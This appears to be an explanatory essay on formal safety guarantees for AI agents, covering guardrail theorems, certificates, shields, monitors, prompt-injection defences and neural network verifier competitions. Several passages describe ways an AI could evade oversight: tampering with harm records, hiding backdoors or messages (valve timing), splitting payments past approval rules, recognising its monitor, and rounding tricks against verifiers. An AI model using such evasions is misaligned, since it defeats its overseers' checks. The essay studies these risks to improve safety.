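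Their simpler theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. With enough data, the theory that maximizes

P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

gives a probability of harm at least as high as the true one. The theorem doesn't tell anyone how much data is enough, and an agent's observations are not independent draws, because its earlier actions affect what it sees.

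The other theorem does not assume independence. The theories are ranked from most to least probable given the data, and a theory is kept if its probability is at least α times the total for itself and all the theories above it. If the true theory had prior probability *p* and α is less than δ*p*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability of harm given by any remaining theory, for all times and all actions at once.

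The proof bounds the probability that the evidence is badly misleading. Suppose W is 1 divided by the current probability of the true theory. The expected value of W never rises, so the chance that W ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. If W never grows that much, the true theory's probability stays above δ*p*, which is more than α, so the true theory stays on the list.

For the plant, suppose there are three theories about the failure probability of a Strained plant:

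| Failure probability | Prior | After 200 Strained steps without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.921 |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.073 |
| 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.006 |

To get 95% confidence whichever theory is true, the engineers need α below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, say 0.009. At first the guardrail has to consider all three theories, so it rejects the original policy. After 200 Strained steps without a failure, it no longer has to consider the last theory. The worst remaining case is 0.02, which gives 0.00388, so the policy passes.

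The example also shows that collecting data on a working plant could cause the catastrophe the engineers want to avoid. Even if the true failure probability is only 0.01 per Strained step, a plant has an 87% chance of failing at least once in 200 such steps. The engineers would therefore need data from test rigs or old records.

The theorem also requires that the true theory be on the list with a prior above zero, and to choose α, the engineers must know roughly how large that prior is. Kosoy and Appel designed their approach for cases where no such list can include the true theory. Bengio and colleagues count this requirement among their open problems and hope to replace full theories with partial explanations.

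One experiment tested the guardrails on an "exploding bandit" with ten arms, where a reward that is too high ends the episode in an explosion. A hidden string of ten bits determines the average rewards, so there are 1,024 theories, all equally likely at the start. The experiment ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps each. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked little and the agent often died. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like a simple guardrail that averages over the theories, sometimes with more deaths and less reward.

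For 95% confidence, the theorem needs α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is a very cautious setting. At the settings that were useful, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. At large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5.

Even the guardrail that used the true theory let many agents die when it allowed a 10% risk of death per action. Twenty-five actions at that risk give a 93% chance of death, so a limit on the risk of each action can't replace a limit on the total risk over the whole sequence.

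Tampering with records is a further problem. One theory may predict when harm occurs, while another predicts when someone *records* harm. Until someone first falsifies a record, the data fit both theories equally well. A guardrail that waits for the data to choose between them can't block the first attempt at tampering, but one that keeps both on its list can, provided that the first theory counts tampering as harm.

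The calculations were feasible because there were only 1,024 theories. For realistic problems, Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the probabilities. They warn that the agent proposing the actions might then learn to exploit errors in the estimates. The theorem bounds the harm when the probabilities are exact, but they have no comparable bound for learned estimates.

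### Checking the model while the agent runs

Engineers can also watch for signs that a model no longer matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues propose run-time monitors for self-driving cars, which would check the model's assumptions on the road and switch to a backup system if those assumptions fail. Ammann's 2026 thesis for *Safeguarded AI* includes such monitoring among the programme's aims.

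How much this helps depends on what the monitor can detect. Suppose the verifier approved a plant on the assumption that a Strained plant returns to Normal with probability 0.95, but the true figure is 0.93 and the missing 0.02 is added to the probability of moving to Catastrophe. A monitor that counts returns would need about 1,500 Strained steps to tell the two apart with a 5% error rate in each direction. At the true failure rate, that many steps would produce 45 catastrophes on average. The monitor is therefore unlikely to detect small errors in the probabilities of rare events before a catastrophe occurs.

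A monitor is much more effective when a single observation can refute the claim it checks. If the proof assumes that the bearing stays below 50 degrees, one reading of 55 is enough to trigger the backup. This is a reason to base proofs on limits that sensors can check rather than on exact probabilities.

The backup has to work from whatever state the plant is in when it takes over. Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more conservative one. Before each step, the system checks whether the simple controller could still recover if the advanced one acted. If it couldn't, the simple controller takes over. The advanced controller then needs checking only about two steps ahead. But someone still has to prove that the simple controller can recover, and that proof also depends on a model. The design helps most where a safe state is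 easy to reach, as when a plant can shut down, and is harder to apply to an aircraft in flight.

The guarantee holds only if the model of the world is sound, and monitoring tests part of that condition. One critic of Ammann's post called monitoring an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That would be right if the guarantee were unconditional.

### Can anyone model people and biology well enough?

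*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs will only ever cover "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. In Dickson's example, engineers proved that the Perseverance rover's onboard software was free of certain design errors, but they had no proof about its landing on Mars or about what would happen if a transistor failed.

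Biology is a particularly hard case because proving that a DNA synthesizer can't make anything dangerous seems to require predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does in a human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said this was asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", given how much human genetic material scientists don't yet understand.

To show that a virus can't infect people, Ammann would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair could let the virus in. She answers that this doesn't require simulating a body, because the calculation covers only a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometers. The test is conservative, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. The proposal makes the problem much smaller, but it is sound only if these protein interactions are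 the sole route to infection. It could also pass a sequence that does harm without infecting anyone, such as a gene for a toxin. Ammann says that current capabilities fall short of the larger biosecurity system she would build on this test.

The critic who commented on monitoring also called it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible. Sound approximations do exist, since a model in which anything can happen is sound. The dispute is about whether people can exclude enough possibilities to leave a useful policy, without wrongly excluding any. The answer probably differs between a power grid and a human cell.

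Dickson also objects that a proof needs detailed data about the starting state. A map of one cubic millimeter of human brain, published in 2024, takes up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that even with perfect physics, people can't determine whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. Ammann replies that a model with ranges doesn't need complete data, since it can cover every starting point consistent with what people know. This is logically correct, but covering more starting points can raise the worst-case probability of catastrophe. If the operators of the original plant don't know whether it starts out Normal or Strained, the worst-case probability of catastrophe within three steps rises from 0.0019 to 0.0114, and the policy fails.

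Dalrymple and colleagues propose modeling people with a set of possible behaviors, without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier must then show that the specification holds whatever people do within that set. This avoids having to build an accurate model of a human mind, which they note would itself be a form of artificial general intelligence. However, the set can't include everything. If it includes a resident of the town poisoning the reservoir, no policy for the waterworks can pass, but excluding that possibility means making an assumption about people.

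Such assumptions are easiest to defend for large groups. If 10,000 households each use 400 liters of water a day on average, with a standard deviation of 200 liters, and they vary independently, the standard deviation of the town's total is only 0.5% of its average. But households would no longer vary independently during a heat wave or after a rumor of a shortage, and an AI system that talks to the residents could start such a rumor. Ammann concedes that her approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual people in ways that don't average out, and she does not recommend it for chatbots.

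Another commenter asked her how anyone could soundly approximate human psychology, or stop an AI from exploiting it. Her post proposes limiting what the AI can communicate. If a problem has exactly one correct solution, and the AI must prove that it has found it, the AI can only give that solution or decline, which leaves no room for a hidden message. The commenter asked how much valuable work fits this description. In 2026 Dalrymple estimated that such tasks generate 5% to 12% of GDP.

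Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict only the part of the world that one plan depends on, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might try. The AI's model might also be unreadable.

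Their other reply is that every safety method, including testing, relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that building a formal model at least means writing those beliefs down. The comparison is fair, and written assumptions are easier to criticize and monitor, but people may still be unable to write down enough of them. The promising uses Ammann lists mostly involve systems that engineers already describe with equations, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

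## Experiments that produce a controller together with its proof

Engineers have good equations for pendulums, water tanks and aircraft. Since 2022, several research groups have used such equations to train neural network controllers and prove how each one behaves in the modeled system. This is the closest existing work to Dalrymple's plan to train an agent inside a model and then verify it. So far, complete proofs of this kind cover only very small systems, whose state is described by at most five numbers, or at most four when the same procedure also trained the controller.

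### A number that tends to fall

The proofs use a function that gives each state a number, low for safe states and high for unsafe ones. If the number never rises on average from one step to the next, it is unlikely ever to get very high. A function with this property is called a supermartingale certificate.

Suppose a system has a danger level from 0 to 10. At each step the level rises by one with probability 0.25 and falls by one with probability 0.75, and it stops for good at 0 (safe) or 10 (catastrophe). Give level *k* the number 3ᵏ. The expected number after one more step is

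0.25 × 3ᵏ⁺¹ + 0.75 × 3ᵏ⁻¹ = 0.75 × 3ᵏ + 0.25 × 3ᵏ = 3ᵏ

so the expectation never changes. A system that starts at level 1 has an expected number of 3 forever. Catastrophe has the number 3¹⁰ = 59,049. If the system gets there with probability *q*, this outcome alone contributes 59,049*q* to the expectation, and no other outcome can contribute a negative amount. Therefore *q* is at most 3/59,049, or about 0.00005. The exact probability is 2/59,048, about 0.00003.

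The same argument works for any function V that is never negative and whose expected value never rises:

P(V ever reaches λ) ≤ V(start) / λ

The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues used this inequality to limit the chance of badly misleading evidence. The list of upper bounds for the three-state plant was also a certificate of this kind, with the state including the number of steps left. That plant eventually fails with probability 1, so no certificate could give a useful bound for it without a deadline. The danger level needs no deadline because it usually settles at 0.

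A looser certificate can be more robust, because its slack can cover some errors in the model. The function 2ᵏ shrinks by an eighth on average at each step, and it bounds the chance of catastrophe starting from level 1 by 2/1,024, or about 0.002, which is nearly 40 times the bound from 3ᵏ. But 2ᵏ remains valid as long as the probability that the level rises is at most 1/3 at every step, even if it varies, while 3ᵏ stops working as soon as that probability exceeds 1/4.

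A function that only has to keep a system away from bad states is known as a barrier certificate. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a version that also proves that the system reaches a goal. To guarantee success with probability *p*, their function V must never be negative and must meet three conditions:

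- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − *p*) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − *p*), its expected value falls by at least some fixed amount at each step.

By the inequality, V reaches 1/(1 − *p*) with probability at most 1 − *p*. It also can't keep falling forever, because it would become negative. The system must therefore reach the goal safely with probability at least *p*. For the danger level, V = 2ᵏ/2 meets the conditions with *p* = 511/512, or about 0.998.

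### The training loop

A pendulum's angle and speed can take any value in a range, and nobody can guess a formula like 2ᵏ for a system with a neural network in control. Žikelić and colleagues therefore use a second neural network as the certificate and train the two networks together:

1. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a starting policy, with a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for entering an unsafe state.
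2. Training adjusts the certificate network until it roughly meets the conditions at a set of sample states.
3. A verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space.
4. If the check fails somewhere, the offending states join the samples, training adjusts both networks, and the verifier tries again with a finer grid.
5. The loop ends when the check passes or time runs out. In the latter case, the answer is "unknown".

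As with the untrusted AI in Dalrymple's plan, errors in training can't produce a false guarantee as long as the verifier is correct.

The verifier can't visit infinitely many states, so it covers the space with a grid. It needs to know how much anything can change between grid points, which depends on how steep the networks and the equations of motion are. The limit on a function's steepness is its Lipschitz constant. At each grid point *x*, the verifier demands that

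E[V(next state)] < V(x) − τK

where τ is the largest distance from any state to a grid point, and K combines the steepness of the policy, the certificate and the equations. If this holds at a grid point, the expected value also falls at every state within τ of it. With K = 50 and τ = 0.01, for example, V has to fall by more than 0.5 on average at the grid point. Steeper networks need a finer grid, so the training also penalizes steepness. To check the other conditions, the verifier pushes ranges of inputs through the certificate network layer by layer, as network verifiers do.

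### From 90% to 99.9999%

The 2022 experiments covered three tasks, each with two state variables and equations that the researchers supplied. The tasks were to steady a simple system using controls of limited strength, to balance a pendulum upright despite random disturbances, and to steer an agent past two obstacles. With a three-hour limit, the loop proved success probabilities of at least 93.3%, 92.1% and 90.4%.

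The researchers also tried to repair poor policies, which they made by cutting the initial reinforcement learning from 100 rounds to 20. When they froze these policies and trained only a certificate, the loop failed on all three tasks. When the loop could also change the policy, it proved 96.7% for the simple system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but still failed on the pendulum. These results favor training the policy and the certificate together over training an agent first and hoping a proof exists, although a failed search does not show that a policy is unsafe.

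Longer tasks were much harder. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to cross a floor of nine rooms from one corner to the opposite one without touching certain walls, while noise disturbed every step. The state still had only two variables, the agent's coordinates, but the loop found no proof for the whole trip. They then split it into shorter trips between rooms, each with its own policy, certificate and four-hour limit. The loop found proofs for nine of these, with lower bounds on the probability of success between 57.7% and 75.1%. Three of the nine form a complete route, and multiplying their bounds (0.723 × 0.615 × 0.745) gives a guarantee of about 33%.

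In the plotted runs, the agent never touched a wall, so its true probability of success is probably much higher than the guaranteed minimum. Although "failure" here includes never arriving, a guarantee that allows failure two times in three is of little use against catastrophe.

The 2023 paper also tightens the bound. If V shrinks on average by a factor γ at each step, and the system needs at least N steps to reach an unsafe state, the researchers can multiply the old bound on the failure probability by γᴺ. In the example, the danger level needs nine steps to climb from 1 to 10, and 2ᵏ shrinks on average by a factor of 0.875 at each step, so the bound falls from 0.002 to 0.0006.

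Proving high probabilities also required an extremely fine grid, because the certificate becomes so steep. To prove 99.9999%, it must climb from 1 in the starting states to a million in the unsafe ones. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train the network to output the logarithm of the certificate, which only has to climb from 0 to about 14. For the danger level, this replaces the curve 3ᵏ with a straight line. They also found a better way to calculate limits on steepness.

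With these changes, the loop proved 99.9999% on all four of their two-variable tasks, in less than three minutes on average. On one of these, the pendulum, their own version of the older method proved at most 80%. With three variables, the loop proved 99.9999% on one task in about eight minutes and 99.99% on another in about seven. With four variables, half of the ten runs produced proofs of up to 99.99% within 90 minutes.

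Proofs are easier to find for smooth policies, which is one drawback of the method. Badings and colleagues also started from policies trained with standard reinforcement learning, without any penalty on steepness. Most of these led to proofs of 99.9999% too, but with one group of settings, two of the training algorithms gave worse results after a million steps than after 100,000. On two tasks, the loop could no longer find a proof in half an hour. Finer settings solved this problem.

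### More variables and continuous time

The experiments so far use discrete time steps, but many engineering models use continuous time. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extended the method to continuous-time models for existing controllers. In *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), Kong, Escobar and colleagues made the method scale better and also trained the controller.

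Kong and colleagues divide the state space into cells, compute the worst possible violation of each condition within each cell, and train the network to reduce the total, rather than waiting for a verifier to find violations. Once the total is zero, the certificate is valid and needs no further check. During training, the program splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighboring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

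To measure how the method scales, they certified a standard random process, geometric Brownian motion, with different numbers of variables. The required success probability was 95% each time:

| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

The earlier continuous-time method ran out of memory at three variables. The new one handled five, but its number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Adding the fifth multiplied the running time by 27, and if a sixth did the same, the run would take over a month.

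Training a controller as well as verifying it takes longer. The hardest example was NASA's XV-15, an aircraft with rotors that tilt, as it moves from near-hover to forward flight in random disturbances. The model has three state variables and comes from equations that an engineer wrote for a flight simulator in 1988. The program took almost 23 hours to produce a controller and a proof that the controller completes the maneuver safely with probability at least 95%. In simulation the controller always succeeded. The model describes a real aircraft, but its three variables cover at most forward, vertical and pitching motion, and the proof doesn't cover anything else a pilot deals with.

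Kong and colleagues also offer a much faster method with a weaker guarantee. It checks the conditions at randomly chosen states and adjusts the last layer of the certificate network so that they hold at all of those states. With a million samples, this took 94 seconds for a system with ten variables. With near certainty, the conditions then hold everywhere except in a region covering at most about 0.013% of the state space. Nobody knows where this region is, and the success probability is guaranteed only if the conditions hold there too. A backdoor that responds to a rare combination of sensor readings could fit inside the region, so for an agent that might have hidden aims, the method loses the main advantage of a proof over a test.

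Systems without randomness also become harder to verify as they get larger. Their certificates are Lyapunov functions, which must decrease at every step rather than on average. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) adapted α,β-CROWN, a leading network verifier, to check these functions, but still found verification "hard to scale to higher dimensions" because the bounds become too loose. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to use the same verifier during training. The verifier's bounds change smoothly as the network changes, so training can directly improve the worst case over a whole cell, as Kong and colleagues do.

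In all these experiments, people wrote the equations and chose the distribution of the noise.

### Turning the agent's own scores into a proof

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a network to approximate a value function, which estimates the total future reward from each state, giving less weight to later rewards. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) proved in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with the right reward, this function can also serve as the certificate.

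Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it spends at its goal, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%. The value is 10 if the robot stays at the goal, 9 if it starts one step away, and 8.1 if it starts two steps away. Subtracting these values from 10 gives 0, 1 and 1.9, so the difference shrinks as the robot approaches the goal. Abate and colleagues show that this works for a large class of temporal-logic specifications, including "visit A and B again and again, and never enter a hole". It also works with infinitely many states, provided that the policy satisfies the specification with probability 1 and that the expected time to reach the rewarded states has an upper limit.

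They tested the idea on a 20-by-20 grid where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and sideways otherwise. For each of eight specifications, they took one policy that always satisfies it and one that sometimes fails. The certificate passed for all eight good policies and failed for all eight bad ones, and the model checker PRISM gave the same results.

The grid has two variables, and the researchers knew every probability and calculated the values exactly. An ordinary model checker can already handle such a model, as PRISM did. The theorem would be more useful for large or continuous systems, but there the value function would be a neural network's approximation, which might fail the check. Abate and colleagues leave those experiments to future work, and report that no method yet learns such certificates from data for the full class of specifications. The certificates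 also cover only success with probability 1. One of the rejected policies satisfied its specification 83% of the time, but the method can't certify that figure, which limits its use for coarse preferences that allow a small chance of failure.

### Shields

A shield checks an agent's actions while the agent runs, so nobody has to prove anything about the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) computes a shield from a simple model of the agent's surroundings and a rule written in temporal logic. The computation treats everything outside the agent's control as an opponent in a game and finds all the states from which the agent can keep to the rule whatever the opponent does. The shield then blocks any action that could lead out of those states.

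In an example similar to one of theirs, the shield must keep a 100-liter water tank from ever overflowing or running dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, people draw off up to 1 liter per second, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The tank could lose 3 liters before a newly closed valve can reopen, so the shield allows closing only when the tank holds more than 3 liters. The tank could gain 6 liters before a newly opened valve can close, so the shield allows opening only at 94 liters or less. Once the three seconds are over, the shield forces the valve shut above 98 liters and open at 1 liter or below, and otherwise lets the agent choose.

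The shield works however large or strange the agent's network is, because computing the shield doesn't require examining the network. It also protects the system during training, when an agent's actions are most erratic. The guarantee doesn't reduce the agent's performance as long as the agent would have stayed within the limits anyway. In the 2018 experiments, which included a simulated car and the game Pac-Man, some shielded agents learned faster than unshielded ones. A person has to write the model, which here needs only two variables, the water level and the time since the valve last moved. A vague model makes the shield more restrictive. If the valve might let in as much as 10 liters per second, the agent could open it only at 70 liters or less.

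When every action carries some risk, a shield can't allow only perfectly safe actions. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) use a model checker to calculate how risky each action is and block those that are much riskier than the safest one available. This limits the risk of each action but not the total risk over a long run. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues tested had the same weakness. Some shields for continuous systems estimate safety statistically. Žikelić and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the errors in these estimates add up at every step, so such shields do not suit long tasks.

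Finding all the safe states is hard when a system has many continuous variables. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by training a backup policy solely to return the system to a small region known to be safe. As in the simplex architecture that Ammann describes, the program checks while running whether the backup could still recover, instead of mapping the safe states in advance. The backup is also a learned network, but the shield relies on a check of what it would do rather than on its training. According to the paper, training alone is not enough. Many "safe" reinforcement learning methods add a safety constraint to the training objective, but the constraint often comes from a learned network, and the optimization may not satisfy it.

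A shield can protect against an agent's hidden aim only if the aim requires an action that the model classifies as dangerous. The tank's shield stops an agent from flooding the building, but the agent could still send someone a message by timing when it opens and closes the valve.

### Checking a policy after training

When the model is finite, a model checker can examine a trained policy exactly. COOL-MC, a tool that Gross, Jansen and colleagues released in 2022, connects standard reinforcement learning software to the model checker Storm. The user writes the model once, in Storm's input language, and COOL-MC uses it for both training and checking.

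To check a policy, the tool begins at the starting state and queries the network for an action. It adds only the states that this action can lead to, queries the network at each of them, and repeats until no new states appear. Storm then computes the probabilities in the resulting Markov chain. If a model has a million states but the policy reaches only 5,000 of them, the tool needs just 5,000 calls to the network. One of Dalrymple's readers thought this approach could never handle the number of states in the world.

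The demonstrations used small problems described by a few whole-number variables, such as a taxi that must deliver passengers without running out of fuel. The method handles any network that always picks the same action in the same state, and its answer is exact up to rounding. It would find a controller's New Year's Eve backdoor if the model included the clock and the policy could reach midnight. It doesn't change the policy, so it neither reduces performance nor helps improve a policy that fails. The loop of Žikelić and colleagues both checks and improves a policy, but it handles far fewer variables than a discrete model can have.

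### Neural networks as proofs about chips

In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues use a network only as a certificate. The system they verify is an existing digital circuit written in a hardware language. They run the circuit on random inputs, train a small network on the results, and use a logic solver to check whether the network meets the conditions for a certificate in every state. If it does, the circuit satisfies its temporal-logic specification.

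This can be much faster than exploring the states. For example, a circuit that counts down from a 32-bit number and must eventually raise a signal at zero has about 4.3 billion counter values. The counter's current value can serve as the certificate, because it falls at every tick and can't fall below zero. The solver only has to confirm that a single tick always lowers the value, which it can do with algebra instead of visiting each value. Real circuits need more complicated functions, which the network has to find.

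On a set of standard hardware designs, the method outperformed leading academic and commercial model checkers. It also handled much larger state spaces than the experiments with pendulums and aircraft. But digital circuits are easier to verify, because they have no randomness or continuous physics, and the design is an exact model of the logic, so nobody has to estimate one. The method doesn't change the circuit, so the guarantee has no effect on the circuit's performance. Results like this support Dalrymple's claim that untrusted learning can speed up sound verification, but they are weaker evidence about policies that act in the world.

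### Rules for language-model agents

There are no equations of motion for a language-model agent that reads email, runs programs and moves money, so researchers have gone back to shields, which check each action the agent requests before a computer carries it out.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) enforces rules written in a small language, each naming an event, a condition and a response. For example, a rule might make the program stop and ask the user before the agent runs a command that deletes files outside the project folder. These rules prevented over 90% of unsafe actions by agents that write and run code, and all of the hazardous actions in a set of household-robot tasks. The checks took milliseconds. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the risks in the robot tasks. Enforcing the rules was easy, and most of the remaining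 danger came from cases that no rule described.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) addresses a narrower threat, in which an attacker hides instructions to the agent in a web page or an email. In the paper's system, CaMeL, one language model sees only the user's request and turns it into a program. Another reads the untrusted text but can't use tools. The software that runs the program records where every piece of data came from and checks that record against a security policy before each action. For instance, it can refuse to send a private document to an address that appeared only in an incoming email.

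CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test set for such attacks, while an undefended agent completed 84%. This is an unusually clear measurement of how much a guarantee reduces task completion, and a loss of seven percentage points may be acceptable for an agent with access to a bank account. The guarantee is that hidden instructions can't change which actions the program takes or send data where the policy forbids it. It doesn't cover a harmful request from the user, or a false statement in an email that the agent accurately repeats.

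*Pro2Guard* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, comes closer to a world model. It sorts an agent's past behavior into a small number of abstract states, estimates a Markov chain from the records, and uses a model checker to calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state. If the probability is too high, it intervenes early. At cautious settings, it intervened in time in up to 93.6% of unsafe household tasks. The calculation is exact for the estimated chain, but the chain describes past behavior, and a new version of the language model, or one that has learned to recognize the monitor, could behave differently.

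Rules and monitors like these are practical even for the largest models, because they don't require analyzing the network. But without a model of how actions affect the world, they can only guarantee properties of the actions themselves. If a rule requires a person's approval for any payment above $1,000, the agent can get around it by making two payments of $600. The designer can fix this by keeping a running total, which adds a state variable to the rule. But the agent could also persuade an employee to make the payment, and no check on the agent's own transfers would detect that.

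## Competition results for neural network verifiers

Training a controller together with its certificate requires a program that can prove that a neural network satisfies a property for infinitely many inputs. Since 2020, researchers have compared such programs at the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organizers run every entry on cloud machines of equal cost, using networks and properties that universities and companies propose.

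### Bounding a network and splitting the problem

Suppose a network with two ReLUs opens a valve according to a sensor value *x* between −1 and 1. The opening is

max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1)

As *x* increases from 0 to 1, the opening rises to 0.5 and then falls back to 0. The property to prove is that the opening never exceeds 0.6.

Bounding each ReLU separately is too crude. The first ReLU outputs at most 1 and the second outputs at least 0, so this method only shows that the opening is at most 1.

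The leading verifiers keep track of how both ReLUs depend on *x* by placing each one between two straight lines. Between −1 and 1, max(0, *x*) never rises above (*x* + 1)/2, the line that joins its values at the two ends. From below, a ReLU with input *z* outputs at least α*z*, for any slope α between 0 and 1. With α = ¼, the second ReLU outputs at least (2*x* − 1)/4, so the opening is at most

(x + 1)/2 − (2x − 1)/4 = 0.75

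No other slope gives a lower bound on the maximum here, and 0.75 is still above 0.6. The verifier therefore splits the problem according to whether the first ReLU is on:

- If it is off, *x* is at most 0, both ReLUs output 0, and the valve stays shut.
- If it is on, it outputs exactly *x*. With α = ½, the second ReLU outputs at least *x* − ½, so the opening is at most *x* − (*x* − ½) = 0.5.

Both bounds are below 0.6, which completes the proof. The method used here is branch and bound, applied to ReLUs. Dalrymple would let an untrusted AI guide the same method. A larger network may need very many splits, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

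In a deep network, the verifier carries the lines from layer to layer, a method called bound propagation. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026, automatically adjusts the slopes to tighten the final bound and uses a graphics processor (GPU) to work on many cases at once. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the input range for small networks and splits on ReLUs for large ones. Most tools also search for a counterexample, since a single input that violates the property disproves it.

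SuperSimple, a 2026 entry that did not use splitting, proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. This comparison exaggerates what splitting adds, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the people who proposed some of the benchmarks had removed properties that simple bounds could prove.

### The results for 2025 and 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that seven tools completed the competition, which had 16 benchmarks in its regular track and nine in its extended track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. In both years, tools earned 10 points for a correct answer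 and lost 150 for a wrong one.

The 2026 regular track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%) and all 245 instances in the extended track. Vibecheck solved 92% of the regular instances and PyRAT solved 79%. An instance counts as solved if the tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample, and 1,182 of α,β-CROWN's answers were counterexamples. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN refuted 36.

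The results varied greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | about 90 seconds | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
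| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The two small transformers account for 77 of the 209 regular instances that α,β-CROWN failed to solve.

The overall figure of 94% depends heavily on who chose the instances. Proposers removed many easy ones, but the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. The figure also does not measure progress since 2025, because the benchmarks changed. For example, VGGNet-16 moved up from the extended track. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed for year-to-year comparisons.

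Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, was largely written by an AI system. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had Anthropic's Claude Code write it over two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. It finished close behind a tool built on years of research, and the organizers found no wrong answers from it.

### Wrong answers and rounding

Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organizers marked wrong. Agate had 955, which its developer blames partly on a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. These counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't show how often a tool reported that an unsafe network was safe.

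False proofs are also hard to catch. The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they usually don't know the right answer in advance. If a tool reports that a property holds, they mark it wrong only if someone produces a valid counterexample. For example, the tool SobolBox samples the network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound", yet 204 of them earned full points, and the organizers penalized only two of SobolBox's answers.

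The best score on the vision transformers is also in doubt. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

Two benchmarks test soundness directly. One turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, and SuperSimple got 14 of the 100 wrong. The other, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on the 60 SoundnessBench instances. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, gave one wrong answer on it, its only one in the competition.

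Even a verifier without bugs can be wrong about the running program, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to *x* and then subtracts it. In exact arithmetic, the output is *x*. Standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic has no number between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so for any *x* from 0 to 1 the output is 0. A verifier that assumed exact arithmetic would prove that the output is at least 0.5 whenever *x* is, which is false for the real program. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but someone who wanted to hide a behavior from the verifier could build one.

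Rounding also caused problems for the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only if a small tolerance was allowed, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if it breaks the property with no tolerance when the organizers run the network. Their run also involves rounding, so the result in very close cases still depends on their software.

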